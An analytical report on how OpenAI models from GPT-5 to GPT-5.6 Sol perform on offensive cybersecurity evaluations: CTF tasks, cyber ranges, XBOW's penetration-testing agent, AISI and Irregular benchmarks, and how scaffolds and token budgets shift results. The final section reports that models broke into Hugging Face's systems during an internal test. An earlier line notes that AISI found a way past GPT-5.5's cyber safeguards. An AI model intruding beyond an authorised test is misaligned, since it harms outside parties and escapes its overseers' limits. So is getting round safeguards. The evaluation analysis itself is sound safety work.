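The first test used more than 100 public CTF tasks at high-school, college and professional levels. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools, and a scaffold let it run commands much as a person would. OpenAI ran each task 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, which still scored highest on the professional tasks.

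The second test was a cyber range, an imitation computer network in which the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. In one of the five scenarios, the model had to exploit a badly written web server, steal cloud credentials and use them to change a network rule. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times, and GPT-5 solved none of them unaided. When OpenAI supplied a rough plan, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones.

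If GPT-5 had a 10% chance of solving a scenario on each attempt, it would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. Thirty straight failures therefore make a success rate above 10% unlikely for any of the five scenarios in that scaffold, but a rate of 2% or 3% would be hard to detect. OpenAI had just seen an example with its earlier model ChatGPT agent, which failed one scenario in all 16 attempts when first tested, then succeeded once in 30 when OpenAI ran more. One success in 30 implies a pass@12 of 40%, because a random 12 of the 30 attempts will include the successful one 40% of the time.

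A second sign that OpenAI's tests understated GPT-5's capability was that the smaller and cheaper gpt-5-thinking-mini did better on the range. It solved one scenario twice without help and, when given a rough plan, became the first model to solve the hardest of the five. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model usually stopped sooner. If so, the larger model's score of zero reflects its persistence as well as its hacking knowledge. OpenAI also wrote that its results were probably "lower bounds on model capability", since a better scaffold could raise them substantially.

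### Irregular's evaluation

OpenAI also asked the AI security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, to test GPT-5. Irregular allowed the model 50 turns on each of its private challenges and used techniques meant to bring out the model's best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

OpenAI's summary of this work reports that GPT-5 clearly improved on o3, completing several challenges that o3 had failed and doing better on those both could solve. In one of the newly solved challenges, GPT-5 had to steal a file from a computer on a small network. After a direct attack failed, it searched a shared storage server and found logs of how the target communicated, along with the key used to sign the network's server certificates. It used these to forge a certificate, redirect the target's traffic to itself and pose as the server the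 target was trying to reach. The target then sent it the file.

This is impressive work, but GPT-5 could not do such work dependably. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes how the model sometimes identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, in some cases because it judged the approach unlikely to work. At other times it used its turns on simpler ideas that failed. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 was smarter than earlier models but not a dependable offensive tool, and that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

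### XBOW's agent and its figures

XBOW sells an automated penetration tester, software that tries to hack a client's website and reports any way in that it finds. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, August 15, 2025) describes what happened when the company put GPT-5 into this software.

XBOW's scaffold has three layers. The lowest is a set of tools built for language models. Human testers use a web browser and programs such as Burp Suite, which intercepts web traffic, but these are hard for models to operate, so XBOW wrote replacements with more suitable inputs and outputs. The middle layer is a team of agents that specialize in different kinds of vulnerability and examine the same website repeatedly from different angles. The top layer is a coordinator that decides where to look next, ranks the leads and tracks what the agents have found.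 XBOW also has validators, programs that check each exploit before the software reports it.

Before GPT-5, XBOW's best results came from a mixture of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Ziegler (2025) explains in *Agents Built From Alloys* that the software picks one of the two models at random for each step. Both models share a single conversation, and each takes the other's messages to be its own. The mixture, which XBOW calls an alloy, did better than either model alone because Sonnet was better at some steps and Gemini at others.

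De Moor and Ziegler gave four main comparisons between GPT-5 and the alloy, and each measures something different.

The first is the success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark, which rose from 55% to 79%. Its tasks resemble CTF exercises and are taken from open source projects. The agent is told which part of a website to examine and what kind of flaw to expect, and has to prove that it can exploit the flaw, so the score measures exploitation more than discovery. In Ziegler's July experiments, it had 80 iterations (single actions, such as a terminal command or a short script) to do so. The rise is still large. Two separate runs of the alloy solved 68.8% of tasks between them in July, so if XBOW kept the benchmark the same, one run with GPT-5 beat two runs with the best earlier engine.

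In the second comparison, a single run of the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the old agent had found, while a single run of the old agent found 23% of those that the GPT-5 agent had found. These percentages are shares of different lists, so they can't be compared directly as success rates. If both lists come from single runs and the old agent's list has 100 vulnerabilities, the two lists share 70. Those 70 are 23% of the GPT-5 agent's list, which therefore has about 304 vulnerabilities, or about three times as many. This calculation doesn't work if XBOW compiled either list from several runs, though the asymmetry would still favor GPT-5. The GPT-5 agent also missed 30% of what the old agent had found.

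The third is speed. The median number of iterations needed to craft an exploit fell from 24 to 17. De Moor and Ziegler take this as a sign that GPT-5 goes more directly to its goal, and they may be right. But they also observed that GPT-5 often packs a long sequence of commands into one iteration, combining a search with the next step of the attack, so some of the drop may come from doing more in each iteration.

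The last comparison used live websites on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to look for flaws. XBOW had run its agent on them at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and it repeated the run with GPT-5 a week later. With GPT-5, the agent hacked nearly twice as many different targets in the same time. This is the most realistic of the four figures but probably also the noisiest, because both runs were short and the sites could have changed in between.

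False alarms mostly fell as well. When the agents looked for flaws that expose a website's files, 18% of the old agent's reports were false. The GPT-5 agent made almost twice as many findings, and none was false. XBOW disclosed that its validator sometimes accepted invalid GPT-5 exploits for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run code in another visitor's browser. A few of the successes in that category may therefore not have been real.

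### Whether the scaffold made the difference

XBOW kept its platform the same and replaced the alloy with GPT-5. Its figures show that GPT-5 performed better on that platform than the alloy did. They don't measure how much the platform improved GPT-5's performance, though the title of de Moor and Ziegler's post credits the platform with unleashing hidden power in the model. Project Naptime did measure the effect of a scaffold, by testing one model on the same tasks with and without it.

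The two sets of results fit together like this:

| Model | In OpenAI's scaffold | In XBOW's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About level with GPT-5 on CTF tasks | Disappointing, with no score given |
| GPT-5 | About level with o3; no range scenario solved unaided | 79% on XBOW's benchmark |
| Sonnet/Gemini alloy | No result | 55% on XBOW's benchmark |

A score for o3 in XBOW's scaffold would be the most useful additional evidence. If o3 did far worse there than GPT-5, the scaffold would have revealed a difference between two models that looked equal in OpenAI's tests. De Moor and Ziegler remark only in passing that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", which supports their view but is too vague to be strong evidence. Irregular's finding that GPT-5 could solve challenges that o3 could not is better evidence that the two models were not equal.

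Even with that score, the tasks would differ. XBOW's agent attacks websites, while OpenAI's CTF set also covers cryptography, reverse engineering and attacks on compiled programs, and its range scenarios require the model to move through a network. A model could get much better at web hacking and hardly improve at the rest. De Moor and Ziegler also credit part of the result to the model itself. They were struck by GPT-5's ability to write long, working shell scripts, and think OpenAI probably emphasized this skill more in training.

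XBOW also had a commercial reason to present the result as it did, since the more a scaffold matters, the more its product is worth. Nobody can rerun the main comparison without the company's software. This is a reason to treat "doubling" with some caution, but it gives little reason to think there was no improvement.

A later test suggests that GPT-5 can hack well without an agent as elaborate as XBOW's. For *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), Palisade entered the model in three live competitions with newly written challenges that it could not have memorized. The researchers pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a four-sentence prompt, or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in the hardest competition, between two of the best teams in the world, and in roughly the top tenth in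 the other two.

In one challenge, GPT-5 had to recover a secret signing key from 19 signed messages. The signing program hid the key by adding random noise, but the noise was lopsided. Each message leaked 40 readings of every bit of the key, and each reading was right about 58% of the time. With 760 readings per bit, a simple count was enough to tell the ones from the zeros. GPT-5 worked this out in 35 minutes. Only 8% of human teams solved the challenge, and their median time was almost six hours.

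GPT-5's rankings make it look somewhat stronger than it was, since it solved only ten challenges across the three competitions. Reworr and colleagues also got their three featured solutions from GPT-5 Pro, which does more computation in parallel. OpenAI had not rerun its safety evaluations on GPT-5 Pro because it considered the results for the ordinary version a good proxy. Still, a general chatbot with a person relaying error messages is a much simpler scaffold than XBOW's. OpenAI's CTF results may look unimpressive and Palisade's strong partly because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while Palisade compared it with human teams, most of which could not solve the hard challenges either.

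Irregular's complaint about reliability helps reconcile its verdict with XBOW's. Suppose a model finds the right approach to a vulnerability one time in five. Someone watching a single attempt would call it unreliable, but ten independent attempts would find the vulnerability 89% of the time. XBOW's software can easily start new agents, send them in from different angles and use validators to discard the failures. This scaffold makes up for the model's unreliability, provided that failures do little harm and a program can recognize success. Both conditions hold for a website that has invited hackers to test it, but would hold less well for a guarded network, where each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

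OpenAI's CTF figures already allowed for twelve attempts, so repetition alone does not explain the disagreement. But each attempt in OpenAI's tests started from scratch, with ordinary tools and no coordinator to pass on findings from earlier attempts.

De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment, and strictly speaking they did not contradict it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 could not solve its range scenarios "unaided". XBOW never ran those scenarios, but pointed out that aid might come from software instead of a person.

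The weak point is OpenAI's step from the scores to the rating. If the scores are lower bounds, GPT-5's real ability may be above the High threshold. To rate GPT-5 below High, OpenAI also had to assume that a better scaffold would not bring it up to that threshold. GPT-5's failures on Irregular's hard challenges slightly support that assumption, but XBOW's result is evidence against it, at least for web hacking.

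### Whether the result would have met the High threshold

XBOW's results provide little evidence of whether GPT-5 meets the first example in OpenAI's threshold for High, which is automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. XBOW's agent finds a way into a website and reports it, but does not then move through the company's network, hide from defenders or steal anything.

The second example, automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, fits much better. After setup, XBOW's agent works without human help. It found flaws in live sites and demonstrated exploits for them. If those flaws were operationally relevant, the agent did what the example describes.

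OpenAI did not define "operationally relevant" in the framework, but it indicated what it meant three months later, when it wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that flaws in web applications have limited relevance compared with flaws in operating systems. This makes sense for many of the flaws XBOW looks for, such as cross-site scripting, which usually harms one visitor at a time. It is less convincing for server-side request forgery, where an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. XBOW's agent looks for these flaws too, and one of OpenAI's own range scenarios uses one as the first step of an intrusion.

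XBOW's engineers supplied much of the skill, so the agent's results don't show what GPT-5 can do on its own. But OpenAI had committed to testing with the best scaffolds available, which only makes sense if an attacker's scaffold counts toward the threshold. The more serious difficulty is how many attackers could have built such a scaffold, since XBOW had a team of security and AI specialists. However, once somebody has written a good one, others can copy it.

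XBOW's agent was already hacking production sites with Sonnet and Gemini, at roughly half the rate it reached with GPT-5. Because OpenAI's High threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks, one could argue that those models had already removed the bottleneck and GPT-5 only raised the rate. That would support GPT-5's rating, but it would also suggest that models from two other companies had reached OpenAI's High level first.

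OpenAI later described the threshold in stricter terms. The framework joins its two examples with "or", but in November OpenAI wrote that severe incidents of either kind had required three skills together: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It added that even occasional mistakes rule out High if they follow a consistent pattern. XBOW's evidence partly covers the first skill and barely covers the other two. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published in December, defines High as the ability to write working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. XBOW's result could meet that definition only if its HackerOne targets count as well defended.

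Under the wording in force in August 2025, one could reasonably argue that GPT-5 in XBOW's scaffold met the second example. The argument was not conclusive, because the severity of the flaws matters and de Moor and Ziegler mainly reported their number. But it would have been a good reason to do one of the "deep dives" the framework provides for, testing GPT-5 in a scaffold like XBOW's against more serious targets.

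### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI cited the rise in its CTF scores, from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as an example of how fast capabilities were improving. Some of the rise certainly comes from the model, but OpenAI also changed how it ran the test.

The main change was that the model could work for longer. A language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Hacking fills the window quickly because every command can produce pages of output. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction, which lets it continue in a new window when the old one is full and so work over millions of tokens. In its cyber tests, OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows, a far larger token budget than one window allows. Token budgets became an issue again with GPT-5.5.

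OpenAI considers this one of the main causes of the improvement. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the "forcing function" was the model's ability to work for extended periods. He added that defenders would easily catch this kind of brute-force attack. The explanation also fits the August results, when OpenAI thought the larger GPT-5 model had done worse than the smaller one because it stopped sooner.

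It is hard to say whether compaction belongs to the model or to the scaffold. OpenAI trained the model to do it, and an earlier model might lose track of the task even with the same scaffold. But the model also needs software that opens a new context window when one fills up, and a tester who leaves that software out will see less of what the model can do.

Irregular's tests give some idea of how much this matters. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction, because it had too little time to experiment with the feature, and found no improvement over GPT-5:

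| Irregular's challenges, November 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

(The set was larger than in August, which may be why GPT-5 now had a hard challenge to its name.)

The simplest reading is that most of the rise from 27% to 76% depended on letting the model work longer. But Irregular used different challenges, and working longer may not help with some of them. The scores at the easy level leave almost no room for improvement, and a difference of two or three challenges at the other levels could be chance. Settling the question would take two more runs on OpenAI's tasks: one of GPT-5 with ten context windows and a scaffold that passes notes between them, and one of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a single window.

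Some of the improvement does seem to come from a different kind of training. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialized for programming, came out before OpenAI had trained any model to use compaction, yet it solved two cyber range scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved six of the eight scenarios OpenAI reported results for, including the online shop that had been the hardest in August, and part of a seventh. The CTF tasks were also public, so a newer model's training data may have included more of the solutions, although nothing OpenAI published suggests that this had a large effect.

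OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity. It recommended harder cyber tests and asked the company to keep ensuring that outside testers could bring out a model's full capabilities. The later GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

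## GPT-5.5: capabilities found by later tests

After GPT-5.3-Codex, the harder question for each new OpenAI model was whether it had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and rated it High, below Critical. Over the next three months, testers published higher scores for the same model, and a new benchmark showed that it could find serious flaws in real products.

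### The evidence behind the April rating

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model had saturated the professional CTF tasks. On OpenAI's cyber range, which now had 15 scenarios, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 14, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI credits the model's persistence, which it thought the larger GPT-5 model had lacked in August 2025.

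High scores like these can't rule out Critical, so OpenAI relied mainly on a more open-ended test called VulnLMP. The model looks for new flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, using a scaffold that lets it pursue many lines of investigation at once. A crash counts only as a lead, and for more credit the model must produce evidence of real security impact that a separate verifier can confirm.

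GPT-5.5 kept up these investigations for days, with some supervision and redirection. In its best runs it gained limited control over a target, such as being able to read or change memory that should have been inaccessible, but it never turned this into a complete exploit. OpenAI thinks the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. The company treats the result as evidence both that GPT-5.5 is High and that it is not Critical.

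Outside testers had early access too. Irregular ran 11 long attack scenarios, and GPT-5.5 solved seven of them at least once. Its average success rate was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the model may remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", a phrase from OpenAI's definition of High. It also found that the model was still weak at operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

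XBOW put the model into its hacking agent, as it had done with GPT-5. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that the agent missed 10% of the known vulnerabilities in XBOW's benchmark, compared with 40% when it used GPT-5. GPT-5.5 did better without access to a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. (XBOW had given GPT-5 a success rate of 79% in 2025, so the benchmark or the way of scoring it has presumably changed.)

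The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found more mixed results. GPT-5.5 beat earlier OpenAI models on the center's automated benchmarks, but experts who questioned the model directly saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. This may be because short expert sessions are better at testing what a model knows than how long it can keep working.

### Level with Claude Mythos Preview

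The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-5.5 about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited it to a small group of users because of its cyber ability.

AISI uses narrow tasks and cyber ranges to test models. The narrow tasks are CTF exercises at four levels, the highest of which requires expert knowledge. The best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

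AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes Mythos as the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers AISI's April 30 evaluation of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and also averaged about 22 steps.

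Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close. A model that succeeds twice in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The published results for GPT-5.5 also vary:

| Published in 2026 | GPT-5.5 on expert tasks | GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| April 23, by OpenAI | 66.7% ± 15.9 points | 1 of 10 |
| April 30, by AISI | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| May, by AISI | Not given | 3 of 10 |
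| July 9, by OpenAI | 85.0% ± 11.6 points | 2 of 10 |

OpenAI's two rows also report AISI's testing. The April card includes a second figure for the expert tasks, a pass@5 of 90.5% ± 12.9 points. (The same card contains the number 71.4%, but there it is GPT-5.4's pass@5.)

The May figure comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also has results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before. The April finding that the two models performed equally well therefore applies to an earlier version of Mythos.

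Other tests separate them as well. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that gives a model an input that triggers a known flaw and asks it to build a working exploit, has 898 cases. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 and GPT-5.5 in 120. With that many cases, the gap is probably not luck. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a reasonable headline for AISI's April results, but the models were not equal at everything. (The post also links to an analysis that makes a similar claim for a smaller, cheaper model.)

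### How the token budget changes the result

AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the expert tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped each attempt at 10 million would have recorded no successes for any model, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos, and could have reached the opposite conclusion.

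AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the most relevant to a serious attack.

To compare models over several years, AISI also runs its narrow tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, that length is about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

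More tokens bring diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so that

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The Last Ones follows a similar pattern. According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced the range, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. AISI later reported an average of 16 with 100 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling was worth just under two steps.

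AISI told OpenAI that GPT-5.5's scores were still rising at the limits of both kinds of test, so one, two or three successes in ten at 100 million tokens is a lower bound on what the model could do with more. An attacker would need no special skill to get this benefit, only a modest amount of money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. If GPT-5.5 cost the same and succeeded once in five attempts, each completed attack would cost about $425.

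Many short attempts also can't always replace one long attempt. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on The Last Ones all ten would presumably fail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using models other than GPT-5.5. Spreading tokens over several short attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least when the model had to build on its earlier work in a software environment, as an intruder in a network does.

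Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model's scores stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. In AISI's cyber tests, the model also received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. An attacker often has this advantage too, since stolen data or a working login is easy to recognize.

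### Why the expert score rose from 71.4% to 85.0%

OpenAI published the July score in its GPT-5.6 system card as a comparison for the new model. It did not state the token budget or scaffold, or explain why the score was higher than in April.

The numbers do show that the set of tasks changed. When a model either solves or fails each of *n* tasks, and *p* is the share it solves, the usual 95% margin of error is

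1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1)).

With 19 of 21 tasks solved, this gives 90.5% ± 12.9 points, which exactly matches the pass@5 result in the April card. With 19 of 20 solved, it gives 95.0% ± 9.8 points, which exactly matches the July result for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI therefore seems to have used 21 expert tasks in April and 20 in July. Its whole suite grew from 95 tasks to 96 over the same period, so it must have added or reclassified other tasks.

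OpenAI probably did not switch from an average to pass@5. If GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of 20 tasks at least once, the same formula would give a margin of error of 16.1 points, but OpenAI reported 11.6.

But removing one task cannot explain the whole rise. AISI made five attempts at each task, so 71.4% in April corresponds to 75 successes in 105 attempts. Even if AISI had dropped a task that GPT-5.5 always failed, the score would have risen only to 75%, or 75 successes in 100 attempts. The other ten points must come from something else, and chance would rarely produce such a large change on the same tasks.

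AISI may have replaced several expert tasks, tested a different version of the model, improved the scaffold or raised the budget. A larger budget is plausible because AISI has said that the latest models score higher with 100 million tokens or more. But eight days after OpenAI published the July score, AISI was still citing 50 million tokens as its setting for the full suite. GPT-5.5's unchanged result on The Last Ones is also little help, since OpenAI may have reprinted the earlier result. The tasks changed, but it is unclear whether the budget or scaffold did too.

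Whatever the cause, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.6 points between the April and July reports. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten points higher than GPT-5.5. Comparing GPT-5.5's April score with GPT-5.6 Sol's July score would more than double the apparent progress.

### FrontierCyber's tests on real products

CTF tasks and simulated networks contain planted flaws. Even benchmarks based on real software usually rely on published flaws, which a model may have memorized from its training data. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark meant to avoid both problems by testing models on current products, such as phones, routers, databases and the software libraries that open images and video.

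Irregular doesn't plant flaws in these products or tell the model where to look. Each challenge specifies the product and its settings, the model's starting access, and a goal. For example, the model might control an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and have to steal a file from the Downloads folder. It can use any method. Irregular hides a string that the model can obtain only by achieving the goal, so grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the exploit.

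Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, or whether it can be solved. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the product's defenses and how thoroughly other researchers have already examined it, then checks the prediction against what models achieve. Irregular also records partial progress. On one phone, for example, it installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser should not be able to access. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

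Some FrontierCyber challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so solving a challenge does not always mean the model found a zero-day. Results also depend on when Irregular runs the test, because vendors fix flaws and Irregular adds challenges. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in July. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model solved 34 of 226 in a later version of the test.

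Irregular had not used FrontierCyber in its April report on GPT-5.5. It ran the older model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, with these results:

| Predicted difficulty | Challenges GPT-5.5 solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 7% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 6% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 did almost as well on Hard challenges as on Easy ones, so the predictions did not separate them well. It solved none of the 12 Elite challenges, but this is weak evidence of a limit. If it had a 5% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all 12 more than half the time.

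More importantly, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and concludes that the older model already had the capability. Irregular does not specify which flaws these were, or whether GPT-5.5 built a full exploit for each. But without the comparison, readers would probably have credited the new model with an ability that had been publicly available since April.

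GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges, or about 5%. That rate is worrying when an attacker can choose among many products and may need only one exploit, though it would be poor for a tool that has to break into one particular phone. A flaw in a popular database is also present on every server that runs the same version with similar settings. Once the model has found and exploited the flaw, people can reuse the exploit without the model until the vendor fixes the flaw and customers install the update. By contrast, finishing the attack on The Last Ones once would not open any other company's network.

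### How much the High rating covers

None of these results shows that GPT-5.5 should have been classified as Critical. A handful of successes on FrontierCyber, some of which may involve known flaws, fall well short of the first condition, which requires zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. The Last Ones is not the hardened target that the second condition requires, because it has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that GPT-5.5 may be able to attack small, poorly protected company networks once it is inside.

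Results were similar on Doing Life, a range with more security measures. It has antivirus software on every computer and disables older protocols, but is about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. In the July results, GPT-5.5 reached step 21 of 23 in one of ten attempts. This is close to a complete attack, but the network still had no human defenders.

The later results weaken part of OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 did not meet the second condition because of the model's "limited performance" at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. FrontierCyber showed that the model could find severe ones in current products, at least occasionally. OpenAI's conclusion still holds because the Critical threshold is so demanding, but the model was closer to it than the April tests alone suggested.

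The High rating covers a wide range of ability. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 the same rating, although that model never finished The Last Ones and averaged 9% on Irregular's long scenarios. It also treats GPT-5.6 Luna as High, although Luna scored lower than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal CTF tasks. Irregular describes High as a "conservative deployment posture" that a warning sign can trigger. This helps explain why models are rated High early, and they can then improve a lot and still have the same rating.

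OpenAI applied different safeguards to different High models. For GPT-5.5, it added restrictions that allowed only vetted users to get help with large-scale vulnerability research or with combining several flaws into one attack. Before release, AISI separately tested the model's cyber safeguards and found a way past them.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar scores on AISI's April tests, but only OpenAI made its model generally available. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have been more cautious than necessary or may have lacked the computing power to serve more users. AISI's results cannot show which company made the better choice, because they measure the models' capabilities and not how well each company could prevent misuse.

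## GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published the system card for its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026, and rated the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. Around the same time, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21, and later that week several AI policy advocates argued that the models had reached the Critical level.

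The event appears to contradict the card, although Sol was not the main attacker. OpenAI had just written that Sol was unable, in testing, to carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The people who disagree about the classification mostly agree about what happened, but they dispute what the Critical threshold means.

### How OpenAI ruled out Critical

Sol scored too high on the easier tests for OpenAI to use them to rule out Critical. OpenAI had replaced its saturated CTF tasks with 63 harder ones, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, and Sol scored 96.7%. Sol also did slightly better than earlier models on CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI ran three more benchmarks (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro) but set no threshold for them and listed them as informational.

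OpenAI assigned only one test, VulnLMP, to the Critical threshold. In this test, which OpenAI had also used for GPT-5.5, the model searches for new flaws in well-defended software. Sol had its targets' source code and a large computing budget, and OpenAI again supervised and redirected its work.

Sol got further than GPT-5.5 had. It used fewer tokens on dead ends, and it gained partial control of a program through a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash it. But Sol never produced a complete chain of exploits, or any other result that the test's separate verifier confirmed as Critical. OpenAI again attributed this to Sol's poor judgment about which leads to pursue.

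The argument from this result to the rating goes roughly like this:

1. A Critical model, given this much computing power and supervision, would produce a complete exploit for at least one of the targets.
2. Sol did not, so Sol is below Critical.
3. Terra and Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, scored lower than Sol on tests such as the CTF set, so they are below Critical too.

Sol's failure is more convincing because Sol had help. But OpenAI did not publish the number of targets or campaigns, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on Sol's success rate, as they can for GPT-5 from its 30 failures on the cyber range. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) repeated the company's warning that such results are only a lower bound.

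A bigger problem is that VulnLMP tests for only one of the framework's two conditions for Critical. Meeting either condition places a model at Critical, so OpenAI had to rule out both. VulnLMP measures whether a model can write exploits for unknown flaws, which relates to the zero-day condition. It does not measure whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack on an organization, which the other condition (the "novel-attack condition") requires.

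For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had bridged this gap by inferring that because the model was weak at exploiting new flaws, it would also fail at new attacks. OpenAI did not restate this inference for GPT-5.6, but its conclusion seems to depend on it. The gap is easy to miss because "end-to-end" can describe either a complete exploit for one program or a complete operation against a company.

### Results from outside testers

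OpenAI also had results from Irregular and AISI, which come closer to testing whole attacks.

Irregular tested Sol without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in deployment. On FrontierCyber, Sol's 19 successes in 197 challenges break down by difficulty as follows, next to its higher rates when Irregular later used a newer version of the benchmark:

| Predicted difficulty | Sol in July | Sol on the newer version |
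|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0% |

Sol's rate on Hard challenges almost tripled. The July figure was an unreliable basis for judging how Sol performs against difficult targets, whether the increase came from the new set of challenges or from a better scaffold.

Some of Sol's few successes were serious. Irregular reports that Sol found a flaw in a widely used open-source database server. The flaw lets someone with a read-only account run commands on the server, which can give them complete control of the database. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit it. Sol also found that a malicious app could read, change or delete other apps' files on fully updated phones from a major vendor.

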